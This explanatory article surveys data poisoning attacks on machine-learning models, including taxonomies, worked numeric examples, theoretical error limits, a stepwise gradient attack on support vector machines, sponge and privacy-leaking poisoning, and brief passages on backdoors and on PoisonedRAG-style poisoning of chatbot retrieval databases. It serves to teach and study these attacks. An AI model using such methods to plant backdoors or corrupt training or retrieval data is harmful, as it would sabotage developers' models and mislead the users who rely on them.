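# Data poisoning attacks on machine learning, from general degradation to the manipulation of single predictions

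## How altered training data changes a model

In data poisoning, an attacker adds, alters or relabels a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model errs in ways the attacker wants. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first known attack to 2006. It targeted software that wrote signatures for spotting computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

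*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with email. A dishonest company sends out a flood of spam containing a competitor's name. The spam filter, which keeps learning from incoming mail, learns to associate that name with spam and sends the competitor's genuine promotions to the junk folder. The attacker only has to supply some of the filter's training examples, without breaking into the filter or touching the competitor's emails.

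Attackers' goals range from making a model fail everywhere to causing one wrong answer about one input. All of these attacks rely on how a model learns from examples.

### Training, loss and clean accuracy

Most research on poisoning concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed number of classes. The developer starts with a training set, examples that each pair an input (an email, a photograph) with a label, the class to which the input belongs ("spam", "stop sign"). The model has adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. A loss function measures how far the model's output for an example is from the label. Training is a search for the θ that gives the lowest loss over the whole training set. The developer then runs the model on a test set, examples held back from training. The share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly is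 its clean accuracy.

Six numbers are enough to see this at work. Class A consists of 1, 2 and 3, class B of 7, 8 and 9. The model has two parameters, one representative value for each class, and it assigns any new number to the class whose value lies nearer. Let the loss be the squared distance between each example and its class's value. The value that minimises a sum of squared distances is the mean, so training yields 2 for A and 8 for B. The boundary falls halfway, at 5, and the model classifies all six numbers correctly. (With so few examples, the six have to double as the test set.)

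Now someone adds the number 20 with the label A. If A's value stayed at 2, the new example would add 18², or 324, to the loss, bringing class A's total to 326. At the new mean of 6.5, the total is 245, its minimum. Training works as designed and finds the best fit to the falsified data, so it moves A's value to 6.5. This shifts the boundary from 5 to 7.25, and the model now assigns 7 to the wrong class.

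### Attacks that resemble data poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier misreads it. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, distinguishes this from poisoning, which corrupts the model itself. The classifier reads the sign correctly again once the stickers are removed, but a poisoned model stays faulty until someone repairs or retrains it.

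Model poisoning means tampering with a model's parameters directly. According to NIST, it occurs mostly when a supplier ships a model with malicious content, or in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and one of them sends the central server a corrupted update. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), a study of how attackers can extract private training data from language models, describes two attackers. The first can inject examples and also rewrite the loss function, a kind of access that, by the paper's own account, may be unrealistic outside federated learning. Only the second, who contributes a small set of examples without touching the training pipeline, the loss or the parameters, is a data poisoner in the strict sense.

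The word "poisoning" is also used for some attacks that don't involve training. Many chatbots base their answers on documents they retrieve from a database. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack on such a database. Adding five malicious texts for each targeted question to a database of millions of documents produced the attacker's chosen answer in 90% of attempts. The attack changed none of the model's parameters, and deleting the malicious texts would undo the damage. NIST classifies this attack as indirect prompt injection, which works through material that a model reads while in use.

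### What the attacker controls

In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) let the attacker replace up to *b* training examples with arbitrary ones, or relabel, add or remove up to *b* examples. The number *b* is the poison budget, which other authors often state as a share of the dataset. Adding the single 20 in the case above takes a budget of one, or 14% of the resulting training set of seven.

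In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes the inputs, usually by an amount too small for a person to notice, and every altered example still carries the label a human would give it. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats both as special cases of free replacement.

An attacker may have to use clean labels because someone else labels the data. In NIST's example of malware detection, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software or some other outside process assigns the label. Clean labels can also help the attacker. *SAGE* points out that such examples survive an inspection that would immediately expose a flipped label. This applies when the inspector compares each input with its label, but a statistical test on the inputs might still detect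 them.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their access, because they have to predict how the poisoned data will change the model. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) divide this knowledge into knowledge of the training data, of the model (its parameters, settings and training algorithm) and of the test inputs that the attacker wants misclassified. They found that earlier accounts left out knowledge of the test inputs, which some attacks need. For example, poison designed around one photograph may not work on another photograph of the same object.

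A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and its training. *Exact Certification* even lets the attacker know the parameter values at every step of training. Few real attackers know this much, but a defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones. Gao and colleagues further distinguish attackers who know the random numbers used in training from those who do not.

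The attacker in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) is near the other end of the range. The attacker contributes question-and-answer pairs to a crowdsourced dataset and knows what the finished language model is for, but not which existing model the developer is building on.

Attackers who know little about the victim's system can train a surrogate model on data similar to the victim's. They know every detail of the surrogate, so they design the poison against it and then plant the result in the victim's data. The method depends on transfer, meaning that poison made for one model also works on another. According to the survey, most attacks without inside knowledge use this method. The survey classifies surrogate attacks as black-box, the usual term for attacks with little or no knowledge, while NIST calls them grey-box because the attacker knows something about the data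 or the model.

### Three training settings

Where an attacker can introduce poisoned data depends on how the victim trains the model. When the victim trains from scratch, the parameters start at random values and the model learns only from the collected data. If some of that data comes from outside sources, it may be poisoned.

In fine-tuning, the victim downloads a trained model and continues training it on a smaller dataset. In the simplest case, the feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an input into a list of numbers, stays fixed, and the victim trains only the final classifier, which takes those numbers as input. This helps an attacker who has a copy of the feature extractor, because they can compute in advance the numbers each poisoned example will produce. When the victim trains from scratch, the feature extractor keeps changing, so an example designed for one version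 may produce different numbers in the next.

A victim without enough computing power may outsource training by sending the data and a description of the desired model to a third party, which returns the finished model. If the third party is the attacker, it controls the whole procedure, and the victim never learns what data it used. This blurs the boundary between data poisoning and model poisoning. Cinà and colleagues note that the victim can still test the model on examples kept back from the trainer. The attacker must therefore deliver high clean accuracy, because the victim would reject a model that performed poorly on those examples.

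### The attacker's optimisation problem

The attacker chooses the data, the victim's training turns the data into parameters, and the attacker's success depends on those parameters. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of another optimisation. In a simplified notation:

> choose P to maximise G(θ\*)
>
> where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

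D is the clean data, P the poison, L the training loss and G the attacker's goal, measured on the trained model. P has to stay within the budget and any limits on individual examples. For an attacker who wants general failure, the survey sets G to the model's loss on clean examples held out of training. For an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, G has to increase both when the model gives that answer and when its loss on everything else falls. The second line, which describes the victim's training, is the same in both cases.

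With six numbers, the problem can be solved by hand. Adding two points at 20 labelled A moves A's mean to 9.2, above B's mean of 8. The model now classifies 1, 2 and 3 as B and 9 as A, so it gets only two of the six right. An attacker who optimises the position can cause the same four errors with a single point at 30, which moves A's mean to 9.

Limits on the examples' values change how much poison an attacker needs. Suppose inputs must lie between 0 and 10, much as the brightness of a pixel has a fixed range. One point at 10 labelled A moves the boundary only to 6, which causes no error, and the attacker needs four such points, 40% of the resulting dataset, to get the example at 7 misclassified. If the attacker instead adds two points at 10 labelled A and two at 0 labelled B, A's mean becomes 5.2 and B's becomes 4.8, and the model misclassifies all six original examples. One can therefore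 tell little from a poison budget without knowing what each example may look like and how well the attacker chose it.

No formula gives θ\* for a neural network, so evaluating one candidate P exactly would take a full training run, and the number of candidates is unlimited. Much of the technical literature is about ways to avoid this computation.

### Why the same poison spreads in one model and stays local in another

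A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training example and gives a new input the label of the closest one. On the clean six numbers it behaves the same as the classifier that compares means, with a boundary at 5. Adding the number 7.4 with the label A makes the two classifiers behave differently. The closest stored examples on either side of 7.4 are 7 and 8, both labelled B, so the nearest-neighbour classifier changes its answer only for inputs between 7.2 and 7.7. It still labels all six original numbers correctly.

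In the mean-based classifier, the same point shifts the boundary from 5 to about 5.7, but 7.4 is still classified as B. To have 7.4 classified as A by adding a single point, the attacker must move the boundary past 7.4, for example with a point at 22, which also changes the class of 7. Because the model has only one boundary, it cannot reclassify 7.4 without affecting other inputs. A more flexible learner can allow the attacker to confine the damage to the chosen input.

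A change with only a local effect can still do harm. If an attacker changes the label of 9 from B to A, the nearest-neighbour classifier gets 9 wrong, while the mean-based classifier still gets all six points right. Flipped labels scattered across a whole dataset would leave a nearest-neighbour classifier with small regions of error throughout.

This makes it harder to interpret an experiment by Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They gave random wrong labels to 20% of 8,000 images of handwritten digits and trained three kinds of classifier. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which both separate classes with flat boundaries, lost 7.05 and 4.95 percentage points of clean accuracy. A random forest, which can draw much more complex boundaries, lost 0.75 points. On pictures of clothing, the losses were 5.00,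 6.00 and 0.20 points. These results fit the idea that damage spreads in rigid models, but a random forest also takes a vote among many decision trees (100 here), so the other trees can outvote a few that a mislabelled example has misled. The experiment, run with a single random seed, cannot separate the two explanations.

Gao and colleagues tested four kinds of model, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to convolutional neural networks (the standard design for images), against poisoning aimed at a single input. Models with higher clean accuracy, including the convolutional network, tended to be easier to fool. The researchers suggest, but do not claim to have proved, that a model which fits its training data more closely is easier to confuse at a single point. Two common techniques for discouraging close fits did not help.

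How flexible a model must be for an attack to work depends on the change the attacker wants. Cinà and colleagues observe that a backdoor, an error that appears only when an input carries a certain mark, requires a model with room for both the original task and the hidden one. Very little room can be enough. Khan and Abusager's linear models have a separate weight for every pixel, which was enough for them to learn a false response to a small white square in the corner of an image while mostly keeping their accuracy on unmarked images.

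## What "indiscriminate" and "targeted" mean

The usual words for the breadth of an attack come from computer security. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) considers what an adversary could do to an intrusion detection system, software that learns to tell break-ins from normal network traffic, and describes attacks along three axes. Influence separates attacks on the training data, called causative, from attacks that only probe a finished model. Security violation separates integrity attacks, which get intrusions classified as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes useless. Specificity, "a continuous spectrum", runs from targeted attacks on one point or a small set of points to indiscriminate attacks on "a very general class of points".

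Four years later, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, kept the axes but tied availability more closely to false positives, harmless inputs that the system blocks. Their examples of poisoning involve a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | The filter learns to let one particular spam message through | The filter learns to block one particular legitimate message |
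| Indiscriminate | The filter learns to let through any one of several spam messages | The filter learns to block much of the legitimate mail |

The top right cell contains a working attack, although many later writers leave no place for it because they use "indiscriminate" and "availability" as synonyms. Barreno and colleagues tested the attack on SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter. To make the filter block one legitimate email that has yet to arrive, the attacker sends spam containing words the email will probably contain. The poison made up 1% of a training inbox of about 1,000 messages. When the attacker guessed half of the email's words, the filter marked 23% of the target emails as spam and 71% as "unsure". When the attacker guessed all of them, it marked 86% as spam and the rest as unsure. The attack violates availability because it denies a user legitimate mail, but it is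 aimed at a single message.

"Indiscriminate" has also changed its meaning. In the 2006 scheme, an indiscriminate integrity attack succeeds if the system permits "at least one intrusion". A spammer with twenty versions of the same advertisement needs the filter to miss only one, and doesn't care which. Today the word usually describes an attacker who wants the model to get as many inputs wrong as possible, a much more demanding goal.

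### Three separate questions

The early scheme covers only classifiers with two classes, harmful and harmless. There, the direction of an error shows whether it threatens integrity or availability, and each input has only one possible wrong label. Neither is true of a classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object. If it labels a frog as a truck, the error is neither a missed intrusion nor a false alarm, and eight other wrong labels were possible.

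*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) added a distinction for such cases, error specificity. A specific error puts the input into a class that the attacker picked (a chosen-class error), while a generic error puts it into any wrong class. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, set this beside the two older distinctions and added privacy to the list of possible violations. One can then ask three things about an attack:

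- What does it violate? It may violate integrity, availability or privacy.
- Which inputs does it affect? It may affect a specific set of inputs or any input.
- Which wrong answer does it produce? It may produce a class the attacker chose or any class but the right one.

The breadth of an attack and the choice of wrong answer can vary independently. Suppose a bank's software reads handwritten digits on cheques. A fraudster may want a particular 1 on one cheque read as a 9, while someone who only wants to hold up that cheque is content with any misreading. A vandal who wants the software to misread cheques in general may also be content with any wrong digit, or may want every digit read as a 9.

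To interpret an attack's success rate, a reader needs to know whether any wrong class counts as success or only the wrong class the attacker chose. For the same attempts, the rate for any wrong class is at least as high as the rate for the chosen class, because it includes every error that produces the chosen class.

The question about violations is harder to keep separate from the question about inputs. Biggio and Roli define an integrity violation as one that evades detection "without compromising normal system operation". An attack that leaves normal operation intact can't cause errors everywhere, so this definition also limits how broad the attack can be. The survey by Cinà and colleagues uses the same definition and matches indiscriminate poisoning with availability, and targeted and backdoor poisoning with integrity. This matching works for most of the attacks in the survey, which deals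 mainly with images, but it doesn't fit the SpamBayes attack on a single email.

### Where the attacker wants errors, and where not

A more exact way to describe breadth comes from Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. They describe an attack by two distributions, where a distribution specifies which inputs occur and how often. On the target distribution the attacker wants errors. On the clean distribution the model must behave as it would have without the poison. Different choices of the two yield the familiar attacks:

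| Attack | Where the attacker wants errors | Where behaviour must stay normal |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | All ordinary inputs | Nowhere |
| Subpopulation | Ordinary inputs that belong to one group | All other ordinary inputs |
| Targeted | A short list of specific inputs | All other ordinary inputs |
| Backdoor | Any input to which the attacker has added the trigger | All ordinary inputs |

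For subpopulation attacks, Jagielski and colleagues turn this into two measurements. A filter function returns 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others. Then:

> target damage = poisoned model's error rate inside the group − clean model's error rate inside the group
>
> collateral damage = poisoned model's error rate outside the group − clean model's error rate outside the group

A successful subpopulation attack does high damage to the inputs its filter selects (target damage) and low damage to the rest (collateral damage). Both measures subtract the clean model's errors, since the attacker didn't cause them. The attack is targeted if the filter selects a single input and indiscriminate if it selects every input, in which case no inputs remain on which to measure collateral damage.

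An attack's score depends on its declared target, as in the example of the six numbers from the previous section. Adding 20 with the label A made the classifier that compares means misclassify only the number 7. As an attack on 7 alone, this scores 100% target damage and no collateral damage. As an indiscriminate attack, it scores only 17%, one error in six. Adding 30 with the label A instead causes four errors, on 1, 2, 3 and 9, which scores 67% as an indiscriminate attack. As an attack on class A, it scores 100% target damage but also 33% collateral damage, because 9, one of the three members of class B, is misclassified too. The kind of attack therefore depends on what the attacker wanted and can't be determined from the poisoned data alone.

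Jagielski and colleagues measure a subpopulation attack's damage on test inputs that the attacker has never seen, so the attack has to generalise beyond a list of chosen targets. They contrast this with an earlier attack whose designers chose a specific set of green car photographs and didn't check whether the attack affected other green cars. Changing the predictions for fifty known photographs is a targeted attack with fifty targets. It becomes a subpopulation attack if the model also misclassifies other photographs of green cars.

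### Why a backdoor is both wide and narrow

In the first three rows of the table, the attacker wants errors on inputs that occur without the attacker's involvement. In a backdoor attack, the target distribution consists of ordinary inputs to which the attacker has added the trigger. Any input can become a target, so in this respect a backdoor attack is as broad as an indiscriminate one. But the attacker wants errors only when the trigger is present, and wants the model to answer correctly on the same input without it.

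So after poisoning the training data, the attacker must also get the trigger into the inputs that the finished model receives. An attacker who can't alter those inputs can't use this kind of trigger, but could still attempt any of the other attacks.

A backdoor can also act as a subpopulation attack if its trigger occurs naturally. The survey by Cinà and colleagues gives the example of sunglasses, which an attacker can add to a picture of a face without hiding the person's identity. If the poisoned model also misidentifies people who were actually wearing sunglasses when photographed, it no longer behaves normally on all ordinary inputs.

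*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) treats an attack on unaltered inputs as a special case of an attack with a trigger. It does this by allowing an "identity trigger", which changes nothing. This simplifies the notation but obscures the fact that only some of these attackers need access to the model's inputs after training.

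### Two meanings of "targeted"

"Targeted" can describe either which inputs an attack is aimed at or which wrong answer the attacker wants. Barreno and colleagues used the first meaning in 2010, writing, "Targeted attacks focus on a particular instance." The second appears in the literature on poisoned classifiers that Fendley and colleagues summarise, where "Targeted attacks attempt to change the classification of a *specific* label", while untargeted attacks succeed with any wrong label.

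The two uses can classify the same attack in opposite ways. Poison that makes a model misread one chosen photograph as anything at all is targeted in the older sense and untargeted in the newer one. A backdoor that sends every image with a yellow square to the class "speed limit" is targeted only in the newer sense. Biggio and Roli declined to follow the naming in a paper on attacks against trained models because "it can cause confusion" with the established sense. Jagielski and colleagues instead add a prefix, calling their attack "class-untargeted" because any wrong prediction for the chosen group counts as success. They note that one could easily change the definition to require a particular class.

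Method names add to the confusion. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Zhe and Sakuma, 2025) lists Targeted Adversarial Poisoning among the techniques for lowering a model's overall accuracy. This method builds its poison from "targeted adversarial examples", which are images altered so that a model assigns them to a chosen class. "Targeted" here describes how the attacker makes the poison, not how broad the damage is.

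Neither sense of "targeted" covers language models well, because a classifier chooses from a short list of answers, while a language model produces a whole text. Fendley and colleagues point out that an attacker may want to change a specific word or a concept in the output. They therefore distinguish a concrete task, such as inserting a given word, from a "meta-task", in which the output must pass some test, such as containing an insult. Many different texts would pass such a test, so the attacker specifies a property of the output but not its exact wording.

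### Two meanings of "availability attack"

For Jagielski and colleagues, an availability attacker is anyone who "wishes to arbitrarily reduce the model's classification performance", whatever the method. Zhe and Sakuma use the term more narrowly, for an attacker who makes imperceptible changes to existing images and adds no new ones. They call attacks that insert extra examples or distort images without limit "indiscriminate data poisoning". In their comparison, both kinds of attack are meant to make the model give a wrong answer on any test input.

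The difference lies in how the attack is carried out. Zhe and Sakuma write that availability attacks work "by perturbing the entire training dataset", although their own method is designed for attackers who can alter only part of it. All the attacks they put under this name are restricted to imperceptible changes. The attacker is also different, typically the owner of the images, who wants to stop others from training on them.

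Jagielski and colleagues state that availability attacks require poisoning a relatively large share of the training data, for example 10% or 20%, while Zhe and Sakuma say that existing ones usually require poisoning all of it. The figures differ because they refer to different attacks. An attacker who can add arbitrary examples has far more influence per example than one who can only alter pixels imperceptibly.

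The meaning of "integrity attack" also varies. Zhe and Sakuma use it for attacks on specific test inputs and exclude backdoors, but Cinà and colleagues count backdoors as integrity violations in their survey. The terms are clearer if "targeted" refers only to attacks on specific, unaltered inputs, "indiscriminate" only to attacks on general accuracy, and "unlearnable data" only to datasets in which almost every example has been altered.

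### An attack on one class of ten

The survey by Cinà and colleagues illustrates indiscriminate poisoning with a classifier for two kinds of road sign. The attacker adds examples that rotate the boundary between the classes, so the model misclassifies stop signs as speed limit signs. This attack may not be indiscriminate, since it targets a single class.

The distinction matters more with ten classes of equal size than with two, where one class may be half of all inputs. Suppose a clean model gets 95% of each of ten classes right, and an attacker makes it fail on every stop sign without affecting the other nine classes. Overall accuracy falls to 85.5%, the same as if the attack had taken 9.5 percentage points from every class. The two attacks differ in target damage and collateral damage, the measurements from the subpopulation paper. With stop signs as the target group, the concentrated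 attack has a target damage of 95 points and a collateral damage of zero, while the evenly spread attack has 9.5 points of each.

The concentrated attack is therefore a subpopulation attack whose group is a class, provided the attacker wants the other nine classes to stay intact. An attacker who wants errors on stop signs and is indifferent to everything else has a narrow target distribution and no clean distribution, and none of the four standard names fits that combination. This case fits more easily into the 2006 scheme, where specificity is a matter of degree.

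### A model that gives right answers slowly

*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that makes a model use more energy and take longer to answer, while aiming to keep its answers correct. In a neural network, many of the artificial neurons output zero for any given input. Multiplying by zero contributes nothing to the result, so some specialised chips save energy by skipping these multiplications. Sponge poisoning trains the network so that more neurons give a non-zero output, and the chip can then skip fewer multiplications.

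The attacker changes what the training procedure minimises:

> (loss on the training set) − λ × (energy use on a subset of the training set)

The first term keeps the model accurate. The second rewards it for using energy, and λ sets the size of the reward. The researchers estimate energy use by approximating the number of active neurons. A neuron with output φ contributes φ²/(φ² + σ), where σ is a small positive number. This contribution is zero when the neuron is inactive and close to one when φ² is much larger than σ. Rewarding large outputs instead would have encouraged a few neurons to produce larger outputs, without necessarily activating more neurons. In the experiments, the attack could cancel almost all of the chips' advantage.

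Sponge poisoning violates availability and affects every input, but it produces no particular wrong answer, so the question about error specificity doesn't apply. A perfect sponge attack adds no misclassifications. Describing it with two distributions also requires specifying which behaviour is meant, because the attacker wants abnormal energy use but normal accuracy on all inputs.

This combination suits an attacker to whom the victim has outsourced training, because a sponge-poisoned model can pass the victim's accuracy check. By the strict definition, though, this isn't data poisoning, because the attacker interferes with the model's parameter updates and needn't alter any example.

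Attacks that slow a model down can also affect inputs in general or only chosen ones. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) examines backdoors meant to raise energy use only on inputs that carry a trigger. The backdoors raised it on those inputs but sometimes failed to keep it low on clean ones. The paper attributes this partly to a model of limited capacity having to meet opposing demands on the two kinds of input.

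### A model that leaks its training data

The survey by Cinà and colleagues lists privacy violations as possible but reports no known poisoning attack that causes them. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) presented one. The attacker can add examples to the training set and later query the trained model. One aim the paper studies is membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular record was in the training set. If the model was trained on records from a medical trial, learning that someone's record was included may reveal their diagnosis.

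The paper proves that the attack can work perfectly against a nearest-neighbour classifier. The six numbers can illustrate this, with a classifier that takes a majority vote among the three closest examples. The attacker wants to know whether the victim's data contain the number 8 with the label B. They add 8 labelled B, 8 labelled A and 8.1 labelled A, and then ask the model to classify 8. If the victim's own 8 is in the data, the three closest examples are the two 8s labelled B and the one labelled A, so the model answers B. If it isn't, the three closest are the attacker's own examples, two of which are labelled A, so the model answers A.

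Neural networks don't allow such a clean method, so Tramèr and colleagues insert several copies of the target image with the same wrong label, which the model learns to predict. If the training data also includes the correctly labelled original, it contradicts the copies and has an unusually strong influence on the model. For one picture of a ship, the unpoisoned model's confidence in the correct label was at least 99.98% whether or not it had trained on the picture. With 16 mislabelled copies, that confidence never exceeded 2.4% when the original was absent, but reached 28.5% when it was present.

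The researchers repeated this for 250 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, eight mislabelled copies per image raised the share of members that the attacker identified from 7% to 59%. Because the researchers attacked all 250 images at once, the data contained up to 4,000 mislabelled copies, and the models' accuracy on test images fell from 92% to 88% as a side effect.

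Tramèr and colleagues call this a targeted attack, which gives the word a third meaning. The target is a training example whose presence the attacker wants to detect, and no particular test prediction has to change. In their untargeted version, the attacker supplies half of the training data, all with the same label, to expose everyone else's records. The poisoning raised the share of training-set members identified from 9% to 16% at the same false-alarm rate.

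Such an attack can still be broad or narrow, but its breadth depends on which records leak rather than which inputs the model gets wrong. The two overlap in the single-record attack, because the mislabelled copies also push the model towards a wrong answer about the chosen image. An attacker who wanted only that wrong answer could plant the same copies as an ordinary targeted attack.

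## Degrading a model with a small share of bad data

In experiments, indiscriminate attackers who supplied a small share of the training examples, such as 3%, have reduced models' accuracy by anything from almost nothing to more than ten percentage points. These losses can be compared with a limit from learning theory, an error rate that no learning algorithm is guaranteed to stay below.

### A limit that holds for every learner

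The limit comes from Kearns and Li's 1993 paper *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which considers a learner that requests examples one at a time. Each example is made up by the attacker with probability β and is otherwise genuine, so β is the poison budget as a share of the whole training set, poison included. The attacker knows the rule to be learned, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

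The proof constructs two possible worlds that produce the same training data but have different correct labels. In a simplified version, one shop's newsletter makes up 3.1% of a user's mail. The user considers the newsletter spam in one world and legitimate in the other, while the correct labels for all other mail are the same in both. The user's filter trains on 10,000 emails. The attacker supplies 300 of them, and about 300 of the 9,700 genuine emails are newsletters.

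In the first world, the genuine newsletters are labeled "spam", and the attacker adds 300 copies labeled "legitimate". In the second, the labels are swapped. In both worlds the training data contains 300 newsletters with each label, and everything else is the same too. The filter therefore has to treat newsletters the same way in both worlds, and in one of them it gets every newsletter wrong, an error rate of 3.1%.

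More generally, let the two truths disagree on a region that contains a share ε of ordinary inputs. Genuine examples from that region make up (1 − β)ε of the training set, and the attacker has to match them:

> β = (1 − β)ε, which gives β = ε/(1 + ε), or ε = β/(1 − β)

A budget of 1% gives a limit of 1.0%, 3% gives 3.1%, and 10% gives 11.1%. Collecting more data doesn't help the learner, because the two labels stay in balance. More computing power doesn't help either, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two worlds.

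The argument assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. A filter that tossed a coin for each newsletter would get half of them wrong in either world, an error of about 1.5%. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that randomised predictions can halve the limit, and that the learner needs only a reasonable number of examples to get arbitrarily close to this lower limit. This settled a question that had been open since 1999.

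The limit is higher if the attacker can see the whole training set before choosing which examples to corrupt. Suppose newsletters make up 6% of the mail, or about 600 of the 10,000 emails. An attacker who relabels 300 of them creates the same tie, and a filter that gives firm answers risks an error of 6%. Blanc notes that this doubled limit applies even if the attacker can change only labels.

Random mistakes are much less harmful. If 3% of all labels were wrong by chance, about 97% of the newsletters would still be labeled correctly, and the filter could follow the majority. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach arbitrarily high accuracy when each label is wrong with the same fixed probability, provided that probability is below one half. When an adversary chooses the errors, the learner's error rate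 essentially cannot fall below the noise rate.

### Why a real model can lose more, or less

A learner can come close to this limit by picking the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the poisoned training set, provided it has enough data and one of the models available to it is correct. Finding that model can take an impractical amount of computation, so most practical methods instead minimise a smoother loss, which can give a single extreme example a great deal of weight.

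In the six-number example, adding one point at 30 with the label A made the classifier that compares means misclassify four of the six numbers. A classifier that chose the boundary with the fewest training errors, with A below and B above, would have kept the boundary between 3 and 7. It would have misclassified the added point but classified all six original numbers correctly.

No learner can guarantee an error below 3.1% on every dataset, but a model's error on a particular dataset can be lower. Kearns and Li's limit assumes that the adversary can choose the worst possible distribution of data, with a disputed region of exactly the right size. A real attacker has to work with whatever data the victim collects.

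### Wrong labels, at random or by choice

Flipping labels at random requires no knowledge of the victim's model. In Khan and Abusager's experiments on handwritten digits, flipping 5% of the training labels lowered the clean accuracy of logistic regression from 90.05% to 87.65% and of a linear support vector machine from 84.00% to 81.25%. The random forest's accuracy fell only from 94.75% to 94.20%.

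More poison didn't always do more harm. On pictures of clothing, the support vector machine lost 5.15 percentage points at a budget of 5%, 6.60 at 10% and 6.00 at 20%. One point is only 20 of the 2,000 test images, so such small differences may be due to chance. The broad contrast between the two linear models and the forest is more reliable, because it appears on both datasets and at all three budgets.

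These figures don't show what a capable attacker could do with the same number of flips. Scattering 300 flips over the 10,000 emails would mislabel about 18 of the 600 newsletters, while concentrating all 300 on the newsletters would produce a tie between the two labels. But the best choice is seldom this obvious, and an attacker can't try every combination, because there are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes how Xiao and Eckert treated the choice as an optimisation problem, using an algorithm that looks for the flips that most increase a support vector machine's error.

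### Moving one example to where it does the most harm

An attacker who can also change the inputs has many more options. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) works out where to place a single malicious example. A support vector machine gives each input x a score f(x), positive for one class and negative for the other. Training searches for a boundary that leaves a wide margin between the classes. An example's hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is +1 or −1 depending on the correct class. The loss is zero when the score has the right sign and is at least 1 in size. Otherwise, it grows linearly as the score moves toward the wrong class.

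The attacker fixes the label of the malicious example, collects a separate set of clean validation examples and solves a bilevel problem:

> choose x to maximise the total hinge loss of f on the validation examples
>
> where f is the support vector machine trained on the clean data plus the malicious example x

Biggio and colleagues avoided retraining the model for each position of x by calculating how the trained model responds to a small movement of x, a technique often called differentiating through training. In the example with six numbers, after the attacker adds x with the label A, the mean of class A is (1 + 2 + 3 + x)/4. Moving x up by 1 therefore raises the mean by 0.25 and the boundary by 0.125, which the attacker can calculate without retraining.

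The same reasoning works without an explicit formula for the trained parameters. At the minimum of the training loss, its slope with respect to the parameters is zero. If x moves a little, the parameters have to move so that the slope is zero again. This gives

> change in the trained parameters per unit change in x = −H⁻¹M

where H describes how the slope changes when the parameters change, and M how it changes when x changes. For the six numbers, H is 8 and M is −2, which gives 0.25 as before. In a support vector machine, the training examples exactly on the edge of the margin satisfy y·f(x) = 1, and they have to go on satisfying it as x moves. This turns the calculation into a small set of linear equations.

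The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Copy an example from the class to be attacked and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the support vector machine with this example included.
3. Calculate the direction in which moving the example would raise the validation loss fastest.
4. Move the example a small step in that direction, and repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

The attack has to move its example in small steps because the equations hold only while the same examples remain on the edge of the margin. It may also stop at a position that is better than those nearby but not necessarily the best overall. With a linear boundary, the damage can keep growing as the example moves away from the data, so the researchers had to limit how far it could move. In a test on artificial points, the example ended up in a corner of the permitted area.

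Biggio and colleagues also tried the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, adding a single image, about 1% of the resulting training set, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Kearns and Li's limit for that share of bad data is about 1%, so the support vector machine was far more fragile than the best possible learner would be. The image's position accounted for much of the effect, because the error rose well above the level caused by the initial flipped label. The finished images looked like blurred mixtures of the two digits, with the foot of a 7, for example, straightened to resemble a 1.

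These example runs used very little data. When the researchers averaged over repeated runs and added more images, the error grew steadily with the budget but varied a great deal between runs. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) later repeated the attack on larger training sets, always with a budget of 3%. The attack became less effective as the training set grew, even though the number of poisoned images grew with it. The jump to 15% or 20% therefore can't be assumed to hold for a dataset of realistic size.

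### Running the training backwards

The calculation with H is impractical for neural networks. H has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so for a small image network with 450,000 parameters it would contain about 200 billion numbers. The time needed to invert H grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The formula also assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, but developers usually stop training a network before that.

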